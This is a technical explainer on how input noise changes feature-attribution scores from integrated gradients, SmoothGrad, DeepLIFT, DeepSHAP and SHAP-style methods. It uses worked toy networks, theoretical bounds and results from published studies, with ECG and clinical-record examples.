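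Guided IG replaces the straight-line path of integrated gradients with one that, at each step, moves only the pixels with the smallest gradients towards their final values. This avoids some of the regions with large gradients. Guided IG produced less speckle than integrated gradients, but that doesn't show it is more stable under input noise. Its path depends on the gradients, so noise could change the path as well as the scores.

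### The baseline and the kinks

The two-unit network shows how much can depend on the baseline. The table gives the integrated-gradients scores of both features before and after the small change in the input:

| Input | Output | Scores with baseline (0, 0) | Scores with baseline (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.99) | 1.414 | 1.41 and 0 | 0.72 and 0.34 |
| (0.99, 1) | 1.407 | 0.70 and 0.71 | 0.70 and 0.35 |

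With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients jumps just like the plain gradient. The kink lies along the line $x_1 = x_2$, which passes through the baseline, so the two paths stay on opposite sides of it. Averaging has no effect because the gradient is constant along each path. With the other baseline, the first path crosses the kink near its end and the second stops just short of it, so the average gradient and the scores change only slightly.

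Whether a zero baseline is worse depends on where the network's kinks are. In a network without bias terms, every first-layer kink passes through zero, so it may be worth repeating a noise test with another baseline.

Goh and colleagues found that the baseline also affects how well integrated gradients identifies important pixels. They replaced the highest-scored regions of 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random values and measured the area under the curve of the model's falling output, where a smaller area means the regions were better chosen. For one network, the area was 23.6 with a black baseline and 21.5 with a baseline of random pixels. Averaging over 20 random baselines lowered it only slightly, to 21.4. A black baseline also gives dark pixels almost no credit, because they hardly differ from it. A flat-line baseline has the same effect on readings near zero in an ECG trace.

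### Smoothness conditions that limit the change

Two properties of a model determine how far noise can move these attributions. The slope describes how fast the output changes, and the curvature describes how fast the slope changes. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, derive limits for a single-layer model $f(x) = H(w \cdot x)$, where $H$ is a smooth activation function. For the plain gradient,

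$$\lVert \text{change} \rVert \le \sup|H''|\,\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert\varepsilon\rVert$$

and for integrated gradients,

$$\lVert \text{change} \rVert \le \Bigl(\sup|H'|\,\lVert w\rVert + \tfrac{1}{2}\sup|H''|\,\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x - x'\rVert\Bigr)\lVert\varepsilon\rVert$$

where $\sup$ denotes the largest value. The plain gradient only needs limited curvature, while integrated gradients needs limited slope and limited curvature. The factor of ½ appears because a point halfway along the path has moved by only half the noise. The distance to the baseline also enters the second limit, but the scores themselves tend to grow with this distance, so a larger limit doesn't necessarily mean a larger relative change.

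Dombrowski and colleagues use the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives, to derive a similar limit on how much a deep network's gradient can change. If the Hessian's size never exceeds $H^*$, noise $\varepsilon$ changes the gradient by at most $H^*\lVert\varepsilon\rVert$. These limits don't apply to ReLU networks, because ReLU has no finite second derivative at its kink.

The limits also describe the worst possible noise rather than typical Gaussian noise. They assume that all the noise lines up with the weights, whereas independent noise values mostly cancel in the sum $w \cdot \varepsilon$. In the single-layer model with an ECG trace of 5,000 readings, the limits are too loose by a factor of about $\sqrt{5000} \approx 71$. They are therefore less useful for predicting a model's stability at 10 dB than for deciding how to improve it.

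### An early test on small images

Dombrowski and colleagues tested the effect of Gaussian noise on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny colour photographs in ten classes. They added noise to all 10,000 test images without retraining the network, and set $\sigma$ to 0.5%, 1% or 2.5% of the range of pixel values. If the pixel values were spread evenly over their range, these levels would correspond to roughly 35, 29 and 21 dB. They then computed the correlation between the clean and noisy attribution maps, where 1 means a perfect linear match.

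For the plain gradient, the average correlation was 0.73 at the lowest noise level, 0.57 at the middle level and 0.32 at the highest. Accuracy, which was 85.75% on clean images, fell much more slowly. The linear example shows the same pattern, but here the cause is changes in the gradient, which noise would not alter in a linear model.

At the highest noise level, the methods differed considerably:

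| Method | Original network | Smoother network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

Integrated gradients was more stable than the plain gradient, but averaging along the path may explain only part of this. Gradient × input reached 0.44 without any averaging, perhaps because it multiplies the clean and noisy gradients by nearly the same image, which makes the two maps more alike.

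The last two methods use modified rules to pass scores backwards through the network. Their high correlations may not be an advantage, since a method that ignored the model could be perfectly stable. Dombrowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which many methods of this type failed basic checks of whether their explanations depend on the model and its training data.

The study is from 2020 and used a network that was small even for that year. It measured the similarity of whole maps, so it doesn't show whether the same few pixels still ranked highest.

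### Making the network smoother

The smoother network in the table combined three changes to training. Weight decay keeps the weights small. Softplus is a rounded version of ReLU without a kink. A curvature penalty adds an estimate of the Hessian's size to the quantity that training minimises. The next table shows their combined effect on the plain gradient at the highest noise level:

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Correlation |
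|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no weight decay | 85.75% | 0.32 |
| ReLU with weight decay | 88.63% | 0.45 |
| Softplus with weight decay | 88.84% | 0.49 |
| The same with a mild curvature penalty | 88.24% | 0.73 |
| The same with a stronger penalty | 86.54% | 0.88 |
| The same with a very strong penalty | 82.72% | 0.90 |

The network with the stronger penalty was more accurate than the original and had far more stable gradients. Only the network with the very strong penalty was less accurate than the original, and its gradients were only slightly more stable than those under the stronger penalty.

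Without weight decay, replacing ReLU with Softplus raised the correlation from 0.73 to 0.81 at the lowest noise level, but only from 0.32 to 0.34 at the highest. This is probably because Softplus smooths the gradient only close to where each ReLU had its kink, so larger noise values can still push a unit's input from one side to the other.

Another way to make networks less sensitive is adversarial training, in which the network learns from images with small changes chosen to cause errors. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, added Gaussian noise to 1,735 ImageNet photographs and compared how the plain gradient ranked pixels with and without the noise. The average rank correlation was about 36 times higher for adversarially trained networks than for ordinary ones. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the average for ordinary networks was at most about 0.03, so noise almost completely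 reshuffled their pixel rankings. However, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 75.6% to 56.3% for one type of network and from 68.9% to 50.9% for the other.

Bhusal and colleagues confirmed the benefit in 2026 on three image datasets, using both the plain gradient and integrated gradients. They compared maps by structural similarity, which measures whether two images have the same local patterns. Ordinary networks had the least stable maps under Gaussian noise. Adversarial training made the maps more stable, and adding a layer that blurs the network's internal features improved them further. But the cost in accuracy was again large:

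| Dataset | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |
| ImageNette | 96.3% | 70.8% | 66.6% |

The comparison included only images that all three networks classified correctly and noise that left the prediction unchanged, so it provides little evidence about the effects of noise strong enough to cause errors.

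Adversarial training made explanations less stable on another measure, the relative change in the attributions divided by the change in the network's raw outputs. For integrated gradients on Fashion-MNIST, this ratio rose from 7.26 to 9.19. Because adversarial training is designed to keep outputs steady, some of the increase could come from smaller changes in the outputs rather than larger changes in the attributions.

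All these remedies require training a different network. They can help a researcher who is still designing a model, but they don't make the explanations of an existing ECG classifier more reliable.

### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input, needs no retraining. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an exact interpretation. With enough copies, the average is the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output at $x$ is the original model's average output over noisy versions of $x$:

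$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\nabla f(x + \delta)\bigr] = \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x + \delta)\bigr]$$

Here $\delta$ is the added noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_s$. This equality holds only for signed gradients. If the software takes absolute values before averaging, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

A single ReLU shows why this helps. Its plain gradient jumps from 0 to 1 as the input passes zero, but its SmoothGrad value, $\Phi(x/\sigma_s)$, rises gradually. With $\sigma_s = 0.1$, moving the input from −0.01 to 0.01 changes the value from 0.46 to 0.54. $\sigma_s$ therefore has to be large compared with the noise already in the input. If it is three times the standard deviation of that noise, shifting the input by one standard deviation changes the value by at most about 0.13.

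Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, argue that SmoothGrad does not really smooth the gradient. They write it as the plain gradient plus a series of terms with higher derivatives, the first proportional to $\sigma_s^2$. This is compatible with describing SmoothGrad as the gradient of a smoothed model, because expanding that gradient produces the same series. But the series requires a function that can be differentiated several times, so the smoothed-model description is more useful for ReLU networks. Both descriptions imply that SmoothGrad explains something different from the original model, and that the difference grows with $\sigma_s$.

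Choosing $\sigma_s$ is therefore important. Goh and colleagues tested a close relative of SmoothGrad called SmoothTaylor, which multiplies each noisy copy's gradient by the copy's distance from the input before averaging. They used 100 copies per image and the same region-replacement test as before, in which lower values are better:

| $\sigma_s$ | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 23.5 |
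| 0.01 | 23.9 |
| 0.1 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 21.2 |
| 0.5 | 21.3 |
| 1 | 21.9 |
| 2 | 23.5 |

With very little noise, most copies stay in the same linear region as the original image and have the same gradient, so averaging their gradients changes little. With too much noise, the copies no longer resemble the image. Because the size of the linear regions varies between images, Goh and colleagues also searched for the best $\sigma_s$ for each image, which reduced the area to 19.6. This result overstates the benefit because they chose each $\sigma_s$ to minimise the same area they reported.

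Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, explain the sensitivity to $\sigma_s$ in terms of frequencies. Here, a high frequency means the output rises and falls rapidly as a pixel's value changes. Taking the gradient amplifies high frequencies and adding noise suppresses them, so the final map mainly reflects a band in between. Doubling $\sigma_s$ halves the band's central frequency. They also prove that, for a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients, changing $\sigma_s$ can make the attributions contradict each other. Two researchers could therefore rank the pixels of the same clean image differently just because they chose different values of $\sigma_s$.

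As remedies, they propose choosing $\sigma_s$ by a rule based on the model's own frequencies, or averaging over many values of $\sigma_s$. Both make the choice less arbitrary, but on ImageNet neither beat the usual fixed setting in a test that removed the highest-scored pixels first. They also note that independent Gaussian noise may suit other kinds of data, including time series, less well. Fixed settings remain common. For example, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, from 2025, uses noise of 5% to 20% of the input range and about 50 noisy copies.

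Smoothing can also hide real differences between models, so a more stable map is not always a more faithful one. Bansal and colleagues found that as they increased the number of copies from 0 to 800, the SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary network grew more similar to the plain gradient of an adversarially trained one, with structural similarity rising by a factor of up to 1.4.

SmoothGrad also cannot remove noise that is already in the recording. When the same averaging is applied to integrated gradients in a linear model, the added noise cancels over many copies, but every copy still contains the original $\varepsilon_i$. The average score is still $w_i(x_i + \varepsilon_i - x'_i)$, so the probability of reversal in the two-feature example stays at 29% at 10 dB, however many copies are averaged.

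## Input noise in DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP

DeepLIFT produces scores similar to those of integrated gradients but needs much less computation. It runs the network once on the baseline and once on the input, then makes a single backward pass, while integrated gradients computes gradients at dozens of points along a path. DeepSHAP repeats the DeepLIFT procedure for a set of baselines and averages the scores.

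### The backward pass

DeepLIFT explains the change in output between the baseline and the input. For each unit in the network, it uses the change in the unit's input, $\Delta z$, and the change in its output, $\Delta y$. The ratio of the two is the unit's multiplier:

$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta z}$$

Shrikumar and colleagues call this the Rescale rule. It plays the part of the slope in ordinary backpropagation. As Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, show, DeepLIFT is the usual gradient calculation with each unit's slope at the input replaced by its average slope between the baseline and the input. To compute the scores, the software:

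1. Runs the network on the baseline and stores the input and output of every unit.
2. Runs the network on the actual input and computes the changes.
3. Computes the multiplier of every nonlinear unit. For a linear step, the multiplier is the weight.
4. Works backwards from the output, multiplying the multipliers along each path and adding the results of different paths.
5. Multiplies the total for each input feature by $x_i - x'_i$.

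Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the value just before a final sigmoid or softmax, because probabilities level off near 1. This choice affects how stable the scores look in a noise test. If the pre-sigmoid value is 0 for the baseline, and noise lowers it from 6 to 4 for the input, the scores explaining that value must fall by a third in total, but the scores explaining the probability fall by only 3%.

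### One unit near its threshold

For a single unit $y = \max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 0.2)$, the value inside the maximum rises from −1 to 0.2, a change of 1.2, while the output rises from 0 to 0.2. The multiplier is $0.2/1.2 = 0.167$, so the attributions are 0.167 for $x_1$ and 0.033 for $x_2$. The gradient at $(1, 0.2)$ is 1 for both $x_1$ and $x_2$.

The table shows what happens as noise pushes the sum of the inputs below 1:

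| Input | Sum | Gradient for each input | Gradient × input | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.2) | 1.20 | 1 | 1 and 0.2 | 0.167 and 0.033 |
| (0.9, 0.15) | 1.05 | 1 | 0.9 and 0.15 | 0.043 and 0.007 |
| (0.85, 0.16) | 1.01 | 1 | 0.85 and 0.16 | 0.008 and 0.002 |
| (0.85, 0.14) | 0.99 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The gradient drops from 1 to 0 between the last two rows, although the input hardly changes. The DeepLIFT scores shrink continuously to zero along with the output. Noise would push the sum below 1 in 2.5% of draws at 20 dB, 13.5% at 15 dB and 27% at 10 dB.

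Continuous scores can still be sensitive to noise. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 1.1 increases its DeepLIFT score from 0.167 to 0.254, and lowering it to 0.9 reduces the score to 0.082. Completeness requires changes of about this size because the output rises or falls by half. The ranking is more stable than the scores. Both inputs have the same multiplier, so their order reverses only if noise makes $x_2$ larger than $x_1$, which happens in fewer than 1% of draws at 10 dB.

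Shrikumar and colleagues found a similar threshold effect in a trained network. They planted short patterns in simulated DNA sequences and compared each pattern's score with how closely the pattern matched its ideal version. Gradient × input scores rose suddenly at a certain match strength, whereas DeepLIFT scores rose more gradually. On handwritten digits, however, integrated gradients performed about as well as gradient × input, which suggests that such thresholds matter less on that task.

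Integrated gradients gives the same scores as DeepLIFT for the single unit. Along the straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 0.2)$, the sum passes 1 at five sixths of the distance. The gradient is 0 before that point and 1 after it, so the average gradient is one sixth, or 0.167. The two methods agree whenever a network applies one nonlinear function to a weighted sum, because the average slope along the path is then $\Delta y / \Delta z$.

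### Why the methods differ in deeper networks

With more than one layer, the agreement can break down. Take a network with two units in sequence, baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$:

$$u = \max(0, x_1 - 0.5), \qquad y = \max(0, u + x_2 - 1)$$

The output is 0.5. DeepLIFT gives the unit $u$ a multiplier of 1/2 and the output unit a multiplier of 1/3, so it attributes 0.167 to $x_1$ and 0.333 to $x_2$. Integrated gradients attributes 0.25 to each input, because the output is positive only over the last quarter of the path, where its gradient with respect to each input is 1.

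The methods differ because integrated gradients averages the product of the two slopes at each point on the path, while DeepLIFT averages each slope separately and then multiplies the averages. In this network $u$ is always on when the output unit is on, and averaging separately loses that information. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) describes DeepLIFT as a layer-by-layer version of integrated gradients that should give similar results when there are few layers. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods agreed closely in practice, including for a large image classifier, as long as the network did not multiply activations together.

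DeepLIFT scores also depend on how a network computes its output. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021), in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, acknowledge that two networks with identical outputs for every input can receive different scores. In a retrained-model test, DeepLIFT scores could therefore change even if the retrained network had learned the same function as the original. Integrated gradients would give both networks the same scores.

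### Noise near the baseline

When a unit's input is close to its baseline value, the multiplier is a ratio of two small numbers. For a ReLU, the exact ratio always lies between 0 and 1, but very little noise can move it across that whole range if the unit's kink is close to the baseline.

The two-unit network of Dombrowski and colleagues shows the effect. Its second unit receives $(x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$, which is zero, at the kink, for a baseline of $(0, 0)$. Changing the input from $(1, 0.99)$ to $(0.99, 1)$ moves this value from 0.007 to −0.007 and the unit's multiplier from 1 to 0. Half the credit then moves to the second feature, as it does with integrated gradients. The unit's output hardly changes, but the DeepLIFT scores jump because the multiplier applies separately to the contributions of the unit's two inputs, about 0.7 and −0.7, which nearly cancel when added.

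Shrikumar and colleagues present continuous scores as an advantage of DeepLIFT, but this example shows that the advantage is limited. Moving the kink away from the baseline turns the jump into a slope, which is steep if the distance is small. If a ReLU switches on at a distance $t$ from its baseline input, its multiplier rises from 0 to ½ as the input's distance from the baseline grows from $t$ to $2t$, so noise about as large as $t$ can change the scores considerably.

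Rounding errors can also make scores unstable. When the change in a unit's input is smaller than $10^{-10}$, Captum's *DeepLift* uses the ordinary gradient instead of the ratio. But 32-bit floating-point numbers close to 1 are about $10^{-7}$ apart, so a difference that is only rounding error can exceed this limit and still be used in the ratio. Captum's documentation suggests adjusting the limit to the model's numerical precision. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) instead adds a small constant to the denominator. Noise at 10 or 20 dB will rarely leave a unit so close to its baseline value, and inputs that nearly cancel are probably a more common cause of unstable scores.

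DeepLIFT's other rule, RevealCancel, addresses cancellation by treating positive and negative contributions separately. It averages the effects of adding the positive part before and after the negative part, then does the same for the negative part. For the minimum function described earlier, the Rescale rule divides the credit as integrated gradients does, while RevealCancel gives each input half, as the Shapley value does.

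RevealCancel can give nonzero scores to inputs whose noise has no effect on the output. Suppose noise turns the input of the unit $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ into $(1.1, -0.3)$. The inputs sum to 0.8, so the output is 0. The Rescale rule gives both inputs a score of 0, but RevealCancel gives 0.05 to $x_1$ and −0.05 to $x_2$, because $x_1$ alone would have switched the unit on. In the DNA experiment, Shrikumar and colleagues got less noisy scores by using Rescale in the early, pattern-detecting layers and RevealCancel in the later, fully connected layer. Captum offers only the Rescale rule, so noise tests that use its DeepLIFT provide no evidence about RevealCancel.

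### Gates and attention

The Rescale rule covers functions with one input, but many networks for time series also multiply activations together. Recurrent networks such as LSTMs have gates, which multiply a signal by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the data. Attention layers multiply pairs of activations, use a softmax to convert the results into a weight for each time step, and multiply those weights by further activations.

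Ancona and colleagues use the function $\max(0, x_1 - 1) \cdot \max(0, x_2)$ to show that DeepLIFT can break completeness if the software uses the ordinary gradient for multiplication. Each factor's multiplier is then the current value of the other factor. With baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(2, 1)$, both factors and the output are 1, so each input gets a score of 1 and the scores sum to 2 instead of 1. Integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 0.75 and $x_2$ a score of 0.25. In a network that adds a product like this to an ordinary path, features in the product would get too much credit and could outrank more important ones even without noise.

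Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT diverged from integrated gradients on an LSTM that classified film reviews, and advise against this form of DeepLIFT for such networks. Shrikumar and colleagues had left recurrent networks as an open problem. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* treats the gates as fixed weights, which avoids double counting but gives no credit to features that act by opening or closing a gate. *Whatcha lookin' at?* (2019), which applies DeepLIFT to a language model, notes that attention complicates the method.

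Captum's current source code handles some of these cases. It splits the joint effect of a multiplication equally between the two factors, which gives 0.5 and 0.5 in the example. It also has rules for softmax and for the matrix multiplications in attention. These rules restore completeness, but Captum still cannot access the operations inside PyTorch's built-in LSTM layers. DeepLIFT results for the same network may therefore differ between software versions.

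### A test on hospital records

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that attention causes practical problems. It compares attribution methods on models that use hospital records to predict death, length of stay or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. For each task, the researchers trained a recurrent network called StageNet, StageNet with an added attention layer, and a Transformer, which relies mainly on attention. This gave nine model-task pairs, and they explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples.

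To score a method, they measured how far the predicted probability fell when they removed the features it had marked as important, and again when they removed those it had marked as unimportant. A good method produces a large drop in the first case and little change in the second. DeepLIFT did worse than randomly chosen features in 3 of the 9 pairs, all among the 6 that used attention. Integrated gradients beat random selection in all 9 pairs and beat DeepLIFT in 8.

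Fan and colleagues suggest that DeepLIFT's layer-by-layer calculation conflicts with "self-repair", in which later parts of an attention network compensate for changes in earlier parts. Another possible explanation is the DeepLIFT code in the PyHealth library, where they released their methods. It applies the Rescale rule only to ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units, and uses ordinary gradients for softmax and multiplications. It then scales all the scores by one factor so that they add up to the correct total.

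With this correction, a completeness check can't find errors, because the scores add up to the right total even if they are divided wrongly among the features. The correction could also be fragile under noise. If the uncorrected scores add up to nearly zero, the factor used to rescale them becomes very large. If noise then changes the sign of their sum while the change in output stays positive, the factor becomes negative and reverses the sign of every score. Newer rules for attention might therefore have given better results.

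Another limit of the study is that its Transformer predicted length of stay with only 24% accuracy, compared with about 58% for the other two networks. Fan and colleagues also added no noise to the inputs, so their results concern how accurate the explanations are rather than how stable. The results still show that a DeepLIFT explanation of an attention network could stay the same under noise and yet be no better than a random choice of features.

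### From one baseline to a background set

DeepSHAP runs DeepLIFT against each of $K$ baselines, called the background set, and averages the scores:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{DeepLIFT}_i\bigl(x, x'^{(k)}\bigr)$$

The original version from 2017 used a single baseline equal to the average input. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) argues for averaging the scores instead of the baselines, and Chen and colleagues show that the two approaches are equivalent for linear models but generally not for others. The single unit with input $(1, 0.2)$ and two baselines illustrates the difference:

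| Baseline | Scores | Total |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.167 and 0.033 | 0.2 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 and −0.4 | −0.2 |
| DeepSHAP: average of the two sets of scores | 0.183 and −0.183 | 0 |
| Single average baseline, (0.4, 0.3) | 0.24 and −0.04 | 0.2 |

Averaging over baselines does not correct the approximations within DeepLIFT, so *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP as biased estimates of Shapley values. With the baseline $(0, 0)$ alone, the exact Shapley value is 0.1 for each input, because neither input activates the unit by itself. DeepLIFT instead gives 0.167 and 0.033.

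### Clean and noisy backgrounds

The background set determines what the explanation compares the input with. Chen and colleagues explained a model's prediction of a 74-year-old man's risk of death. When they compared him with the general population, his age and sex were among the most important features. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more.

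The choice of baseline can affect how much credit noise receives. Suppose a model adds up the squares of all the readings in an ECG trace. With a flat line as the baseline, each reading's score is its square. Noise at 10 dB raises the average square by 10%, so about 9% of the total credit goes to noise, including at readings where the clean trace is flat. If the background instead consists of flat lines with their own noise at the same level, those flat readings score zero on average. The scores then measure how the trace differs from other noisy recordings, so the general noise level gets no credit on average.

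A noisy background does not cancel the noise in a particular input. In a linear model, the noise in many baselines averages out, but each reading's score still contains $w_i\varepsilon_i$. Individual scores in the squares example also still fluctuate.

As with a single baseline, a fixed-model test should use the same clean background for the clean and noisy inputs. In a retrained-model test, taking the background from the new model's noisy training data changes the input, the model and the background together. Repeating the analysis with a clean background would show how much the background contributes.

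### When repeated runs differ

DeepLIFT has no random step, so repeated runs of DeepSHAP differ only if the software or the researcher draws new baselines. *Comparing interpretation methods in mental state decoding analyses with deep learning models* (2022), for example, used 50 random samples from the data as baselines for DeepSHAP, so a new draw could have changed the scores.

Drawing the background at random can change the scores as much as input noise does. Suppose the model is linear and each reading varies across the background traces with a standard deviation equal to the signal's RMS value. The average of 100 baselines then has a random error of 10% of the RMS value, the same as the noise in an input at 20 dB. If a researcher draws separate backgrounds for the clean and noisy traces, the two errors combine to about 14%, and the change of background affects the scores more than the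 noise does.

According to the SHAP documentation, 100 baselines give a good estimate and 1,000 a very good one. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested this range on a three-layer network that predicted deaths in intensive care. For each number of baselines, they explained the same 13,476 admissions with 100 different random sets of baselines. Going from 100 to 1,000 baselines reduced the variance of the scores from 153 to 11 for age and from 27 to 5 for heart rate. If the error shrinks with the square root of the number of baselines, the variance should fall tenfold.

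Feature rankings improved less with more baselines. Yuan and colleagues ranked the features by their total importance over all patients and divided each ranking into quarters. They measured the overlap between the same quarters of two rankings as the number of shared features divided by the number of features in either quarter. The average overlap was 0.87 with 100 baselines and 0.92 with 1,000. The highest and lowest quarters were more stable than the middle ones. Rankings for a single patient could vary more because they aren't averaged over thousands of patients.

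Summarising the training data by a few cluster centres also made explanations vary less between runs when Hwang and colleagues tried it with KernelSHAP and a related sampling method, but the explanations could differ sharply from those based on the full data. Hwang and colleagues point out that a different background changes the quantity being estimated, so agreement between runs does not show that the background was a good choice. Similarly, in DeepSHAP, reusing one saved background removes the variation between runs, but the scores still depend on which traces it contains.

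## GradientSHAP, KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling under noise

GradientSHAP, KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling all rely on random samples, so estimator randomness adds to the effect of input noise on their scores.

### GradientSHAP

GradientSHAP is a randomised form of integrated gradients that works with many baselines. Its formula comes from expected gradients, a method that Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*:

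$$a_i = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $x'$ is a random baseline and $\alpha$ is a random position on the path from that baseline to the input. To estimate the average, the software:

1. Picks a baseline at random from the set.
2. Picks $\alpha$ at random between 0 and 1.
3. Computes the gradient at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$.
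4. Multiplies each partial derivative by $x_i - x'_i$.
5. Repeats these steps and averages the results.

Erion and colleagues wanted a method fast enough to use while training a network. One draw per training example was enough because the errors averaged out over many examples. A single explanation doesn't get this averaging, and they used 100 draws for the attribution maps they published. Captum's default is 5 draws.

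Captum's version can also add Gaussian noise to the input before each draw. The documentation describes this as part of the method, but the default standard deviation is zero, so the noise is off unless the user turns it on. In a noise test, one fixed draw of noise stays in the input throughout, whereas the method's own noise changes with every repetition and partly averages out. If a researcher used this option on a clean trace to run a 10 dB test on a linear model, with one baseline and five draws, the noise in the scores would correspond to about 17 dB.

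### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP needs only the model's outputs. It evaluates the model on coalitions and fits a linear formula to the results:

1. Evaluate the model on the baseline and on the full input. These two outputs fix the constant term $\phi_0$ and the sum of the scores.
2. Draw a random coalition $S$.
3. Build a mixed input in which the members of $S$ keep their real values and all other features take baseline values, and record the output $v(S)$.
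4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sample budget runs out.
5. Find the scores $\phi_i$ for which $\phi_0 + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i$ best matches the recorded outputs, using weighted least squares.

The weight of a coalition with $|S|$ of the $n$ features is

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n - |S|)}$$

With four features, each coalition of one or three features gets a weight of 0.25, and each coalition of two gets 0.125. The formula gives the empty and full coalitions infinite weight, so step 1 treats them as fixed conditions. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting all coalitions with these weights returns the exact Shapley values.

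Software can apply the weights in the regression or in the sampling. Captum samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to $\pi(S)$ and weights each draw equally in the regression. It gives the empty and full coalitions a weight of 1,000,000 instead of infinity.

In a noise test, the features in a coalition keep their noisy values, and the rest are set to baseline values without the test noise. The number of noisy values therefore increases with coalition size, from one for a single feature to all of them for the full coalition.

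### Shapley value sampling

Shapley value sampling estimates the average over feature orders directly. As Captum implements it, the method:

1. Starts from the baseline.
2. Puts the features in a random order.
3. Switches them to their real values one at a time, and credits each feature with the change in output that follows.
4. Repeats this for more random orders and averages each feature's credits.

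The changes within one order add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, so the Shapley sampling scores satisfy completeness even after a single order. KernelSHAP satisfies completeness with any number of coalitions, because step 1 of its procedure imposes it. A completeness check therefore can't reveal sampling error in either method. GradientSHAP satisfies completeness only on average, so a gap between its total and the expected total indicates that it needs more draws.

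### The same response to noise in a linear model

For a linear model with one baseline, all three methods aim at the score $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, as integrated gradients does. The gradient is $w_i$ everywhere, so every GradientSHAP draw gives this value exactly. In Shapley sampling, switching on feature $i$ changes the output by the same amount in every order, so one order is enough. For KernelSHAP, the output for a coalition is

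$$v(S) = f(x') + \sum_{i \in S} w_i(x_i - x'_i)$$

This already has the form that the regression fits, so KernelSHAP recovers the scores exactly once it has enough different coalitions.

Input noise therefore adds $w_i\varepsilon_i$ to the score of each feature $i$ under all three methods. The earlier two-feature example, in which noise at 10 dB reversed the ranking in 29% of draws, also applies here.

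### Different responses at a kink

In nonlinear models the targets differ. With one baseline, GradientSHAP is a random estimate of integrated gradients, as *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) points out, while KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate Shapley values. The two-unit network of Dombrowski and colleagues shows how much this can matter. With a baseline of zero, the exact targets are:

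| Input | GradientSHAP | KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.99) | 1.41 and 0 | 1.06 and 0.35 |
| (0.99, 1) | 0.70 and 0.71 | 1.05 and 0.36 |

The small change in the input shifts half the attribution in GradientSHAP but hardly affects the Shapley values, which change continuously because they depend only on the model's outputs. Baselines away from the kink would reduce the jump, as with integrated gradients.

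### A limit on the effect of noise

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, turn this advantage into a general limit. It covers methods that remove features and compare the model's outputs, including exact Shapley values. It assumes that the model is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a constant $L$ such that changing the input by a distance $d$ never changes the output by more than $L\,d$. If the method replaces missing features with a baseline, or with values drawn from the data without regard to the remaining features, then

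$$\lVert \phi(x + \varepsilon) - \phi(x) \rVert \le 2\sqrt{n}\,L\,\lVert\varepsilon\rVert$$

In a noise test, the noise has norm $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert = \lVert x\rVert \cdot 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$, so lowering the SNR from 20 to 10 dB raises the limit by a factor of 3.2.

The result requires bounded slope but not bounded curvature, so it holds for ReLU networks, which the corresponding bounds for gradients exclude. In the two-unit network, $L$ is 1.41 and the bound for the small change in the table is 0.057. The Shapley values changed by 0.016, whereas the integrated-gradients scores changed by about 1.

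Some versions of SHAP instead draw the missing features from their distribution given the features that remain. For these, Lin and colleagues replace $L$ with $L + 2BM$, where $B$ is the largest possible size of the output and $M$ bounds how fast that distribution can change as the remaining features change. If the features are independent, $M$ is zero. Neighbouring readings in an ECG trace are strongly correlated, so $M$ could be large, and noise in the remaining readings could then change the values drawn for the missing ones.

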